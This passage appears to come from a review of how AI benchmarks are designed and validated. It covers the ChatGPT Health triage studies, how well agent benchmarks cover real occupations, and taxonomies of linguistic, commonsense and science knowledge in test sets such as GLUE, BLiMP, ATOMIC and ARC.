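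A dispute about OpenAI's ChatGPT Health shows that the application can determine what counts as an error. OpenAI says the product can recommend how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) and reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues point out that this figure comes from 16 variants of just four cases, and that the model had to choose one of four letters without asking questions.

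They gave the basic versions of these cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of their answers with the original prompt, but in 50% when patients wrote naturally and the models replied in their own words. All the errors in the second group were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which fell under "within 24 to 48 hours" on the scale instead of "emergency department now". Many free-text answers also included advice to go to hospital if some further sign was present. That may be good advice in a conversation where the patient can check and reply, but it is riskier if the patient reads one message and closes the app. The scorers can't tell which answers are wrong until somebody specifies which of these situations the test represents.

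None of these newer studies compares people using a current model with people without one. They suggest that the Oxford result could be improved on, but they don't replace it.

### How much work the benchmarks cover

Outside medicine, developers rarely have records of real decisions to compare with their items, but they can at least start from a list of what people do at work. O\*NET, a US government database, describes the tasks and activities of about a thousand occupations. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used it to examine 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by using a web browser. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, and a language model labelled a large sample of them with the relevant kinds of work and skills from O\*NET. People who checked 90 of these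 labels agreed with about nine in ten.

The researchers define coverage as the share of categories that have at least one matching task, so a single task about contracts could count as coverage of legal work. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 work domains, which are broad job families (56.5%), and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%).

The number of tasks in each category shows more clearly what is missing. Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and mark. Large benchmarks are not necessarily broad. WebShop has 12,251 shopping tasks and covers 8.7% of domains, while GDPval, which OpenAI built from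 professional work, has 220 tasks and covers 47.8%.

Coverage also depends heavily on who does the mapping. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities and found that they covered only 24, even though it included over ten times as many benchmarks. Yet it counted 21 benchmarks as covering "Assisting and Caring for Others", among them several versions of the college-level test MMLU. Questions about nursing test some of the knowledge that carers need, but not the ability to care for someone.

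These maps are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for showing that a benchmark is adequate. They are most informative for one occupation at a time. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) lists a score of 0.89 for one specialist occupation, based on 145 items, and notes beside it that the items cover 4 of the 13 work activities relevant to the job. An employer can then see that the score leaves out most of those activities.

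### Models with many uses

The application is part of the description of a test, even when the models that take the test have many other uses. Developers could object that a general-purpose model has no single application. People use the same model to write code, plan holidays and ask about a rash, so a test tied to one decision may seem too narrow. But such a model can still take a test designed for one use, just as a student who takes the TOEFL will also use English to make friends.

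A test can have several applications, but each needs its own evidence. Universities use TOEFL scores both to admit students and to place them in language classes. For admission, the score has to be accurate near the pass mark, while for placement it has to separate students at several levels. In medicine, *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) sorts benchmarks by how much independence a system has. Summarization tests provide evidence for uses in which the model explains or rearranges information that someone else will act on. A hospital would need different evidence before letting the same model recommend treatment.

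Different decisions may require opposite test conditions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. Apple has to prepare for a flood of automated submissions, so even a single success is a useful warning, and it makes sense to give the agent a generous budget and help it past incidental obstacles. A company that wants to publish apps this way needs to know how often the agent succeeds without help, which one attempt can't show.

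Many benchmarks have no practical application, because researchers built them to compare models or study a particular ability. Their developers can write that they have not validated the score for any practical decision. An accurate entry for MedQA might be that it compares how well models answer US medical licensing questions, and that nobody has shown it to be a sound basis for choosing a model to advise patients. Companies may still advertise high scores, but a hospital or health service that reads the entry will know it still has to collect evidence for its own use.

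## Taxonomies of linguistic phenomena

The claim that a model knows English is hard to test because almost any result is compatible with it. Linguists have divided English into many smaller regularities, and the claim that a model knows one of these could turn out to be false. For example, verbs agree with their subjects, so a model that knows English should prefer *The cats annoy Tim* to *The cats annoys Tim*. The word *ever* normally needs a negation, a question or something similar, so the model should also disprefer *The truck has ever tipped over*. A developer can list such phenomena in the "target knowledge and skills" row of a test description, and a critic can check each one separately.

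### Test suites of the 1990s

FraCaS, a mid-1990s research project, produced 346 short problems in nine sections on subjects such as quantifiers, plurals and comparatives. Each problem has one or more premises, and all but four have a question about what follows from them. MacCartney later converted the problems into a form that programs can read, in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*.

Many of the problems differ from their neighbours in a single feature. For example, if some delegates finished the survey on time, then some delegates finished the survey. But if no delegate finished the report on time, it does not follow that no delegate finished it. A system that always ignores "on time" will get the first problem right and the second wrong. The sections vary in size, with 80 problems on quantifiers and only 8 on verbs, so a total score would mostly reflect the largest sections.

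*TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes a larger project that ended in 1996 and produced about 5,000 items each for English, French and German. They wanted to test programs such as grammar checkers, so they needed ungrammatical sentences as well as correct ones. They made the ungrammatical sentences by replacing, adding, deleting or moving part of a correct one, so that *He saw the boy* became *He the boy saw*. Each item was meant to test one phenomenon, with simple vocabulary and as few extra words as possible.

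On these items, a commercial French grammar checker handled agreement well but had trouble with complementation (which objects and other phrases a verb or adjective takes). That result was more useful to its makers than a total score would be. The items did not show how often each phenomenon occurs in real text, which Lehmann and colleagues left for future work.

### The GLUE diagnostic set

GLUE's main tasks came from existing datasets, but Wang and colleagues wrote the 1,100 entailment examples in its diagnostic set themselves. They started from a list of phenomena based roughly on FraCaS and arranged it into four categories with 33 finer labels. The table illustrates each label, with → for "entails" and ↛ for "does not entail". The number of examples in each category is in brackets.

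| Category | Label | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (368) | Lexical entailment | *dog* → *animal* |
| | Morphological negation | *affordable* contradicts *unaffordable* |
| | Factivity | I recognize that it rained → It rained |
| | Symmetry/collectivity | John married Gary → Gary married John |
| | Redundancy | They returned back home → They returned home |
| | Named entities | *SNL* is *Saturday Night Live* |
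| | Quantifiers | *most* → *many*, in many contexts |
| Predicate-argument structure (424) | Core arguments | Jake broke the vase → The vase broke |
| | Prepositional phrases | She ate cake with a fork ↛ The cake contained a fork |
| | Ellipsis/implicits | Ana sings and Ben does too → Ben sings |
| | Anaphora/coreference | Ben waved when he arrived → Ben arrived |
| | Active/passive | I saw him → He was seen by me |
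| | Nominalization | I made him resign → I caused his resignation |
| | Genitives/partitives | *the elephant's foot* is *the foot of the elephant* |
| | Datives | I baked him a cake → I baked a cake for him |
| | Relative clauses | The dog that bit the man ran off ↛ The man ran off |
| | Coordination scope | I met old men and women ↛ I met old women |
| | Intersectivity | He is a fake surgeon ↛ He is a surgeon |
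| | Restrictivity | I did all my homework due today ↛ I did all my homework |
| Logic (364) | Negation | The cat sat contradicts The cat did not sit |
| | Double negation | It is not impossible → It is possible |
| | Intervals/numbers | I had more than 2 drinks → I had more than 1 |
| | Conjunction | Ana and Ben left → Ana left |
| | Disjunction | Ana or Ben left ↛ Ana left |
| | Conditionals | If Ana left, Ben left ↛ Ben left |
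| | Universal | All parakeets have wings → My parakeet has wings |
| | Existential | Some parakeets sing ↛ My parakeet sings |
| | Temporal | Mary left before John entered → John entered after Mary left |
| | Upward monotone | I have a pet squirrel → I have a pet |
| | Downward monotone | I have no pets → I have no pet squirrels |
| | Non-monotone | I have exactly one pet squirrel ↛ I have exactly one pet |
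| Knowledge (284) | World knowledge | There are hikes around Mt. Fuji → There are hikes in Japan |
| | Common sense | He sees his barber weekly → He gets his hair cut weekly |

To write an item, the team looked in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers for a sentence they could easily adapt to one of the phenomena. They then edited it into two nearly identical sentences. One pair is *I have never seen a hummingbird not flying* and *I have never seen a hummingbird*. The second entails the first, but the first does not entail the second, so the pair gives two examples with different answers. Its tags are quantifiers and double negation. Many examples have tags from more than one category, which is why the four counts add up to 1,440.

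To check for shortcuts, the team also trained two simple programs on other entailment datasets to guess the answer from the second sentence alone. The programs scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, close to chance for three possible answers. The set therefore doesn't share the shortcuts of those datasets, though it could have its own. For instance, systems of the time did fairly well on universal quantification, apparently because detecting a word like "all" was often enough.

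Wang and colleagues advise readers to compare different models' scores on the same category, but not one model's scores on different categories. They picked the items by hand, so a model may do worse on double negation than on datives only because the double negation items they chose were harder.

Wang and colleagues distinguish world knowledge from common sense by who has the knowledge and how easily it can be stated. World knowledge can be clearly expressed as facts, including less common facts about geography, law, politics, technology or culture. Common sense is harder to express as facts, and they expect most people to have it whatever their culture or education. Some labels are debatable. The inference from a "strongly exothermic" reaction to a hot one is labelled world knowledge, but a chemist might call it part of the word's meaning. Wang and colleagues admit that every item requires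 some knowledge of both kinds, and they use the labels only for items whose answer depends on more than reading the sentences correctly.

### Minimal pairs in BLiMP

An entailment item tests grammar indirectly, because the model also has to draw a conclusion. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) removes that step by comparing an acceptable sentence with a nearly identical unacceptable one, which linguists call a minimal pair. It covers 12 phenomena, divided into 67 narrower contrasts called paradigms, each with 1,000 pairs. The last two columns give the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and of individual people.

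| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Example | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves (not *herself*) | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark (not *boasting*) | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him (not *himself*) | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control/raising | 5 | There was bound to be a fish escaping (not *unable*) | 80.5 | 83.9 |
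| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair (not *chairs*) | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | 2 | Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several (not *one museum and Eva passed several big*) | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | 7 | Brett knew what many waiters find (not *that*) | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke the unicycle (not *broken*) | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? (not *Which is John fixing bikes?*) | 70.6 | 84.9 |
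| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly tipped over (not *ever*) | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than six guys (not *at most*) | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust Kayla (not *disgusts*) | 89.0 | 90.9 |

A program generated the pairs from templates. For each paradigm, a linguist specified the order of the phrases in both sentences, and the program filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. The vocabulary records, for example, whether a noun is plural and which objects a verb can take, so the program can build one correct sentence and one with exactly the intended error. Twenty people then judged five pairs from each paradigm. The majority agreed with the stored answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time.

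The scoring rule uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher probability. With invented numbers, the casserole pair might come out like this:

| Next word | Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence |
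|---|---|---|
| These | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| casseroles | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| disgust / disgusts | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Kayla | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Whole sentence | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

Both probabilities are tiny because any particular sentence is unlikely, but the score depends only on which is larger. The acceptable sentence is three times as probable, so the answer is correct. If "Kayla" had a probability of 0.0016 after "disgusts", the second sentence would have a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹³ and the answer would be wrong, even though the model gave the right verb a higher probability. To see how much such later words matter, Warstadt and colleagues also compared probabilities at the critical word alone, where the pairs allowed it. The results were similar overall but differed for some paradigms.

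GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, compared with 88.6% for people and 50% for guessing. Its scores ranged from 70.6% on islands (parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move) to 99.6% on anaphor agreement. The human scores make it easier to compare categories. GPT-2 scored higher on irregular forms than on control and raising, but it was 12.9 points behind people on irregular forms and only 3.4 behind on control and raising. The overall score weights every paradigm equally, so argument structure, which has more paradigms, counts four and a half times as much as ellipsis.

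Even the score for one phenomenon can combine very different results. After a word like *who*, English needs a gap later in the sentence where a noun would otherwise stand. GPT-2 was right on 97% of pairs where *that* is correct because there is no gap, as in *Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad*, but on only 56% of pairs where *who* is correct, as in *Nina has learned who most men sound like*. A model that always preferred *that* would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. Warstadt and colleagues therefore warn against crediting a model with a grammatical concept based on one paradigm, or type of sentence pair.

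The stored answers are occasionally doubtful too. In one island paradigm, the supposedly acceptable sentence is *Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed*, and individual people chose the stored answer only 61% of the time. GPT-2's score of 35% on that paradigm is therefore weak evidence about its knowledge of English.

BLiMP bases its coverage on the linguistics literature, using syntax textbooks as a guide to what linguists consider important. It acknowledges that there is no agreed list of core phenomena. The contrasts also had to fit a template and keep both sentences in a pair the same length, which rules out most ellipsis, since leaving words out makes a sentence shorter.

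The sentences are often odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for producing little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued in the BLiMP paper that a sentence such as *Sam ran around some glaciers* is equally implausible in its grammatical and ungrammatical versions, so any difference in probability comes from the grammar. This is a good reason to compare sentences within a pair, but not to expect the same accuracy on ordinary text.

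### Real sentences in many languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) builds its pairs from real sentences in treebanks, which are collections of text with the grammatical structure marked. A program finds a subject and its verb, then changes the verb's number, person or gender to create an error.

The program must first check that the change is an error in that language. In the Dutch treebanks, a plural subject before the verb takes a plural verb 98.9% of the time. In Turkish the figure is 16.1%, because speakers can leave the plural off the verb, so the program discards such pairs. The benchmark has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all of which test agreement.

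The best of the 42 large language models, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, both averaged 90.2%. They scored about 98% on the languages with the most text online, but 81.1% and 78.3% on those with the least. Small models trained on a single language were significantly better than all the large ones in 14 languages, so the low scores don't mean these languages are too hard for a language model to learn.

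Some of the variation has little to do with grammar. Models process text in pieces that may be shorter than a word, and they were more likely to choose the wrong verb when the right one was split into more pieces. Further training to turn a model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points on average. Chatbots may have worse grammar, or the training may only change the probabilities of sentences nobody would write in a chat.

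Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) also changed real sentences in *BLiMPPI*, but tested a rarer phenomenon, negative polarity items. These are words like *anymore*, which fits in *She does not drink milk anymore* but not in *She drinks milk anymore*. BLiMP has 7,000 pairs for negative polarity items, but Güven and colleagues point out that all of them are about *ever*. BLiMPPI has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages and covers many polarity items.

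All 12 multilingual models scored above 98% in English, and the best, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 97.9% across languages. The models averaged 77.7% in Icelandic, but there are only 47 Icelandic pairs and six Indonesian ones, so scores for single languages can be unreliable.

Güven and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it. It solved about two thirds of the pairs. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on those pairs and 87.7% on the rest, so a high score may partly reflect familiar word sequences. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest.

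Using real sentences brings its own errors, since a changed sentence may still be acceptable. Reviewers checked samples in 17 languages, and 9.6% of their judgements found that a pair lacked the intended contrast. In English, the figure was 30%. These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the team deliberately included in the samples the pairs on which models most strongly preferred one sentence. The team corrected or removed the faulty pairs they found.

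Neither study includes the strongest closed models of 2026. Scoring a pair requires the probability of every word in each sentence, which companies generally do not provide for these models. Researchers can instead ask a model which sentence is grammatical, but that is a different task. Jumelet and colleagues cite conflicting evidence about which method gives better results.

### Labels before or after the items

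Developers who start from a list of phenomena can make sure that each has enough items. CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, turns this into a general plan for testing language systems. It is a grid with capabilities in the rows, such as vocabulary, negation and handling names, and three types of test in the columns. For a program that rates film reviews as positive or negative, the row for negation might contain:

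- **A minimum functionality test.** The program should rate "The film was not good" as negative.
- **An invariance test.** Changing "wasn't" to "was not" should leave the rating the same.
- **A directional expectation test.** Changing "I enjoyed it" to "I did not enjoy it" should make the rating more negative.

An empty cell in the grid shows the developer what is still untested. But the grid only covers capabilities that somebody thought to list, and the number of items in a row doesn't indicate how often users will need that capability.

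Other researchers collected items before working out what each one required. In *Towards a Taxonomy of Textual Entailments*, Przepiórkowski, Kozakoszczak and colleagues did this with an existing entailment dataset by writing out every step from the first text to the second. In one item, the first text introduces the Kinston Indians as a baseball team and then says that "the team" plays in the Carolina League. To conclude that the Kinston Indians participate in the league, a reader has to replace "the team" with its name, drop the first sentence and some details, and recognize that playing in a league means participating in it.

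The researchers analysed over 120 items in this way and found almost 800 steps, more than six per item. Some steps were so weak that the researchers labelled them "wishful thinking fallacies", which suggests that the dataset should not have counted those items as entailments. Labelling items afterwards can therefore uncover errors in the dataset's answers as well as show which phenomena occur together. But when a model gets an item with several steps wrong, nobody can tell from its answer which step it failed.

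Items with six steps also show why a model can pass a test of each phenomenon and still misunderstand a text. A model that gets each kind of step right 95% of the time will get all six right only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time, if its errors are independent. The steps may also depend on each other. In the baseball item, the reader has to work out who "the team" is before dropping the sentence that names it. BLiMP has no pairs that test this, because each pair isolates a single contrast in a single sentence.

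A longer text adds the problem of finding the relevant sentences, and many conclusions depend on things the text never mentions. Przepiórkowski and colleagues describe an earlier study that labelled 90 entailment items with 36 phenomena, from negation to geographical knowledge. The most frequent label was for common background knowledge and general inferences.

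## Taxonomies of commonsense and science knowledge

The label "common background knowledge" is too broad to help people write or interpret a test. It covers knowing that forests have trees, that a person can have only one father, and that a half-hour drive counts as near. A model might correctly answer questions about the first two and not the third, so a developer who writes that a test "requires common sense" without saying which kind tells readers very little. Several groups have therefore tried to divide common sense, and the related area of school science, into kinds that people can name and count.

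### Twenty kinds of knowledge in entailment items

LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, took their categories from existing test items. They started with 600 pairs from RTE-5, an entailment dataset that matches passages, such as news reports, with possible conclusions. They discarded pairs in which the passage neither supports nor contradicts the conclusion, and pairs that a reader could settle mostly from grammar, synonyms and pronoun references, which left 108. One of the two researchers then spent more than three months writing out the steps from each passage to the judgment that it supports or contradicts the conclusion.

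In one pair, the passage reports that Nadya Suleman gave birth to octuplets in January, and that she now has four of them at home along with her six other children. The conclusion is that she has 14 children. The steps are:

1. Octuplets are eight children (definition).
2. 8 + 6 = 14 (arithmetic).

A system that adds the two numbers in the passage will get 10. The reader must also see that the "other" children are not among the octuplets, but this is knowledge of English, which LoBue and Yates did not count. A stricter version might add that a woman who gives birth to children then has them, which looks like cause and effect. LoBue and Yates acknowledge that reaching the same verdict by different steps might need other knowledge, so their counts depend partly on how they wrote the steps.

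Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, analysed about 20 items from the same dataset and included the linguistic steps in the analysis. One passage mentions three major bombings in less than a week, and the conclusion to be drawn is that they took place in Iraq and killed more than 40 people. The reader has to match each later sentence with one of the three bombings (coreference) and read "more than 30" as "more than 30 people" (ellipsis). The reader must also add these deaths to the 10 from another bombing (arithmetic) and know that Babel province, "the capital" and Abu Ghraib are all in Iraq (geography). Only the arithmetic and geography would count as world knowledge under LoBue and Yates's rules.

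Their 108 pairs required 221 statements of world knowledge, which they sorted into 20 categories. To check whether other people could apply the categories, they had five undergraduates label every statement. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often two annotators choose the same label and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

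| Category | Example | Share of statements | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Canberra is the capital of Australia | 16.5% | 0.93 |
| Functionality | A person can have only one father | 8.7% | 0.66 |
| Definition | A "seat" holds one person | 7.8% | 0.63 |
| Preconditions | A naturalized citizen of a place was not born there | 7.1% | 0.78 |
| Support and opposition | Someone who founds an organization supports it | 6.6% | 0.68 |
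| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people | 6.1% | 0.97 |
| Membership | A minister is part of the government | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| Cause and effect | Someone an organization has welcomed belongs to it | 4.9% | 0.59 |
| Synecdoche | The president of Russia represents Russia | 4.4% | 0.83 |
| Parts | Forests have trees | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| Prominent relationship | A painter linked to a painting probably painted it | 3.8% | 0.15 |
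| Accountability | A nation's military is responsible for its bombings | 3.3% | 0.80 |
| Omniscience | A news report lists every charge against a man | 3.3% | 0.83 |
| Argument types | Only people adopt children | 3.1% | 0.18 |
| Simultaneous conditions | An organization pays its current employees | 2.8% | 0.20 |
| Mutual exclusivity | Nobody works for the government and the media at once | 2.7% | 0.64 |
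| Probabilistic dependency | Two falling share prices are better evidence of a weak economy than one | 2.2% | 0.30 |
| Cultural or situational | A half-hour drive is near | 2.1% | 0.27 |
| Transitivity | If Putin supports a party that supports Medvedev, Putin supports Medvedev | 1.4% | 0.46 |
| Public entities | Berlusconi is prime minister of Italy | 1.4% | 0.43 |

Overall agreement (κ) was 0.68, which is good for 20 categories and untrained annotators. Most of the categories with low agreement depend on the logical form of a statement. For example, "painters paint paintings" describes which relationship probably holds between a painter and a painting, while "people adopt children" describes what sort of thing can adopt, but the two look alike when read quickly. Annotators also confused functionality with mutual exclusivity, and merging those two categories raised κ to 0.78.

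The categories cover 97% of the statements, but LoBue and Yates made them to fit those statements, so the high coverage is unsurprising. One statement that fits no category is that motorcycle manufacturers often sponsor racing teams. Geography leads partly because any statement about places counts as geography, even if it could also go under parts. The more useful result is that only about 40% of the knowledge the items needed was of kinds that researchers had already collected in databases, such as geography and cause and effect.

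### Nine relations fixed in advance

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) started from the categories instead. For *ATOMIC*, a collection of everyday if-then knowledge, they defined nine relations between an event and what people can infer from it, then asked online workers to supply the inferences for about 24,000 short events from stories, books and other sources. The table applies the relations to the event "X pays Y a compliment". Seven of the answers come from the paper, and the other two are invented to complete the set.

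| Relation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why does X do it? | To be nice |
| xNeed | What does X have to do first? | Notice something to praise (invented) |
| xAttr | What is X like? | Caring |
| xReact | How does X feel afterwards? | Good |
| xWant | What does X want to do next? | Chat with Y |
| xEffect | What happens to X as a result? | Y thanks X (invented) |
| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | Flattered |
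| oWant | What do others want to do next? | Return the compliment |
| oEffect | What happens to others as a result? | Y smiles |

The letter x marks the person who acts, and o marks everyone else. Wants lead to deliberate actions, while effects may be involuntary, like a smile. Up to three workers answered each question in their own words, giving up to four answers each, for a total of 877,108 inferences. Other workers checked a sample and accepted 86% as valid. Most of these questions have no single right answer, since someone who pays a compliment may want a chat, a favour or nothing.

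*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) turned ATOMIC into a test of 37,588 multiple-choice questions about social situations, each with one right answer and two wrong ones. One ATOMIC event was "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". A worker rewrote it as a sentence about Alex spilling food, and another worker added that it made a huge mess. A template based on xWant supplied the question of what Alex will want to do next, and the right answer is to mop up.

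Some of the wrong answers were written for a question about a different relation. Workers read the same story but answered what Alex needed to do *before* the spill, and one wrote "get ready to eat". This resembles a right answer in style and topic because it is a sensible answer to another question about the story. To reject it, a model has to distinguish what comes before an event from what comes after.

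The relations therefore determine the content of each question and the mistakes a model can make on it. Questions about wants make up 29% of the test, reactions 21%, descriptions 15%, motivations 12%, and needs and effects together 23%. The best model of 2019, BERT-large, scored 64.5%, compared with 84.4% for people, and did better on questions about motivations than on those about wants or descriptions. Its errors included choosing "arrive at a hotel" as what a guest who was already checking in would want to do next, and attributing the loser's shame to the winner of an arm-wrestling match.

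### What each kind of list leaves out

The ATOMIC relations and LoBue and Yates's categories overlap little. The closest matches are xNeed with preconditions and xEffect with cause and effect, and those two categories account for only 12% of LoBue and Yates's statements. ATOMIC's relations don't cover arithmetic, geography or the parts of a forest, and LoBue and Yates have no category for how people feel, presumably because entailment items based on news rarely require that knowledge. Two tests could therefore both be accurately described as measuring common sense while requiring almost none of the same knowledge.

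A list of categories derived from test items has the same gaps as the items. LoBue and Yates left out temporal reasoning to limit the number of categories, since hardly any of their statements required it. If the list is fixed before the items are written, each item comes with a label, so nobody has to agree on one afterwards. But the label records the knowledge the writer was asked to test, and a model may reach the answer another way. Given only the three answer choices, BERT-large scored 45.5% on Social IQa, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

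Such labels are also hard to reuse. *Semantic Categorization of Social Knowledge for Commonsense Question Answering* (2021) points out that ATOMIC's relation types only work for datasets derived from ATOMIC. It proposes four broader categories: people's feelings and traits, interactions between people, everyday events, and knowledge or rules that people write down, such as laws. These fit more datasets but no longer distinguish, for example, what someone needed from what they wanted.

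*A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) argues that many commonsense tests were put together ad hoc, with little basis in a formal theory of what common sense includes. It cites Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs's theory as an example. Such a theory would at least let developers see what their tests leave out, which they cannot see from a set of news items or a list of nine relations.

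### School science questions

Science tests pose a similar problem, because their questions range from everyday observation to physics. One question in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge asks where a sidewalk will feel hottest on a clear day, which a child can answer without schooling. Another requires schooling, because it asks for the electrical resistance of a unit that draws 3 amperes from a 24-volt supply (24/3 = 8 ohms).

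In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) assembled a benchmark from 7,787 exam questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13. They put 2,590 of these in a Challenge Set because two simple programs both answered them wrongly. One searched for a sentence that stated the answer, and the other chose the option whose words most often occur near the question's words. From a sample of 100 Challenge questions, they listed types of knowledge and reasoning, with an example of each type but no definition.

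Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) supplied the definitions in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*. They dropped one knowledge type, structure, because it was too rare, and kept seven. Ten annotators labelled 192 questions, with at least three annotators per question. Each annotator could give a question several labels, ranked by importance. The counts below appear to cover first choices only.

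| Knowledge type | What the question needs | Example | Majority chose it | All chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | A property of something, short of a definition | Which element makes up most of the air? | 69 | 28 |
| Causes and processes | An ordered series of events | What is the first step in forming sedimentary rock? | 33 | 15 |
| Experiments | Scientific method or laboratory practice | How do scientists try to remain objective? | 19 | 13 |
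| Definition | Only the meaning of a term | What is a worldwide increase in temperature called? | 16 | 5 |
| Purpose | The function of something | What does the circulatory system mainly do? | 13 | 0 |
| Algebraic | Any calculation | What is the unit's resistance? | 5 | 2 |
| Physical model | How things are placed or move | What happens when cold air meets warm, moist air? | 3 | 1 |

For reasoning, Boratko and colleagues asked what a competent student with access to Wikipedia would have to do.

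| Reasoning type | What the student does | Example | Majority chose it | All chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question logic | Uses the options, without which the question makes no sense | Which item is not made from a material grown in nature? | 33 | 2 |
| Linguistic matching | Matches the question with a differently worded fact | Which best describes a mineral? | 31 | 8 |
| Causal explanation | Draws the answer from one fact | Why can steam cook food? | 22 | 4 |
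| Hypothetical | Applies facts to an imagined case | What if the Sun were larger? | 21 | 6 |
| Comparison | Compares things on some dimension | What does a red star have more of than the Sun? | 13 | 3 |
| Algebraic | Calculates | What is the unit's resistance? | 8 | 3 |
| Multihop | Combines at least two facts | Which property of a mineral can you see? | 6 | 0 |
| Physical model | Pictures a physical situation | Where will a sidewalk feel hottest? | 3 | 0 |
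| Analogy | Finds a similar process | Which body system works like messengers in a cell? | 1 | 1 |

Agreement on knowledge types was moderate, with κ = 0.342. For reasoning types, Boratko and colleagues report κ = −0.683, which would mean that annotators agreed far less often than by chance. However, that value doesn't fit their own counts. Suppose each question had exactly three annotators. A question on which all three agree then adds 1 to the total agreement, and one with a bare majority adds 1/3. For reasoning, 27 questions had full agreement and 111 a bare majority, so

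P = (27 + 111/3) / 192 ≈ 0.33

Chance agreement on reasoning types is about 0.19 when estimated from how often each label came first, which gives κ ≈ 0.18. The same calculation for knowledge types gives 0.34, almost exactly the reported value. The negative κ reported for reasoning is therefore probably a mistake, and annotators agreed on reasoning slightly more than by chance, but much less than on knowledge.

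One reason for the difference is that the reasoning a question requires depends on which facts the student finds. A question about giant redwoods asks how trees change energy. A student who reads that trees change solar energy into chemical energy only has to match the wording, but one who reads that *plants* do so must also know that trees are plants, which makes it multihop reasoning. Careful annotators who imagine different sources can therefore label the same question differently and both be right.

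The researchers also tested whether systems failed because they lacked relevant text. Clark and colleagues had released 14 million science sentences, which they estimated held relevant knowledge for 95% of the Challenge questions. Searching with a question's own words often returned useless sentences, but annotators found better ones by rewording the search. On 47 questions, a reading program called DrQA got 7 right (15%) with the automatic search results and 27 right (57%) with the sentences the annotators chose.

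For many of these questions, the text was available but the search failed to find it. The gain is probably overstated, because annotators could look up the correct answer before choosing sentences. The 47 questions also can't be used to estimate how often useful text exists if someone had already found some for each of them. Still, a low score on "basic facts" may come from poor search rather than missing knowledge.

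### Faulty items

A taxonomy doesn't help if a benchmark's items are flawed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis surveyed more than 100 commonsense benchmarks in 2023 and found widespread quality problems, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis et al., 2025). That paper concentrates on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. HellaSwag's developers took the right answers from video captions and how-to articles, and used an early language model to write the wrong ones.

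Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect all 10,042 public validation items, and compared a sample of its judgements with human ones. The model found language errors in 24% of the right answers and 69% of the sets of wrong ones. In 8% of items, more than one answer was correct. In 85%, at least one wrong answer was absurd in itself, such as advice to improve a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

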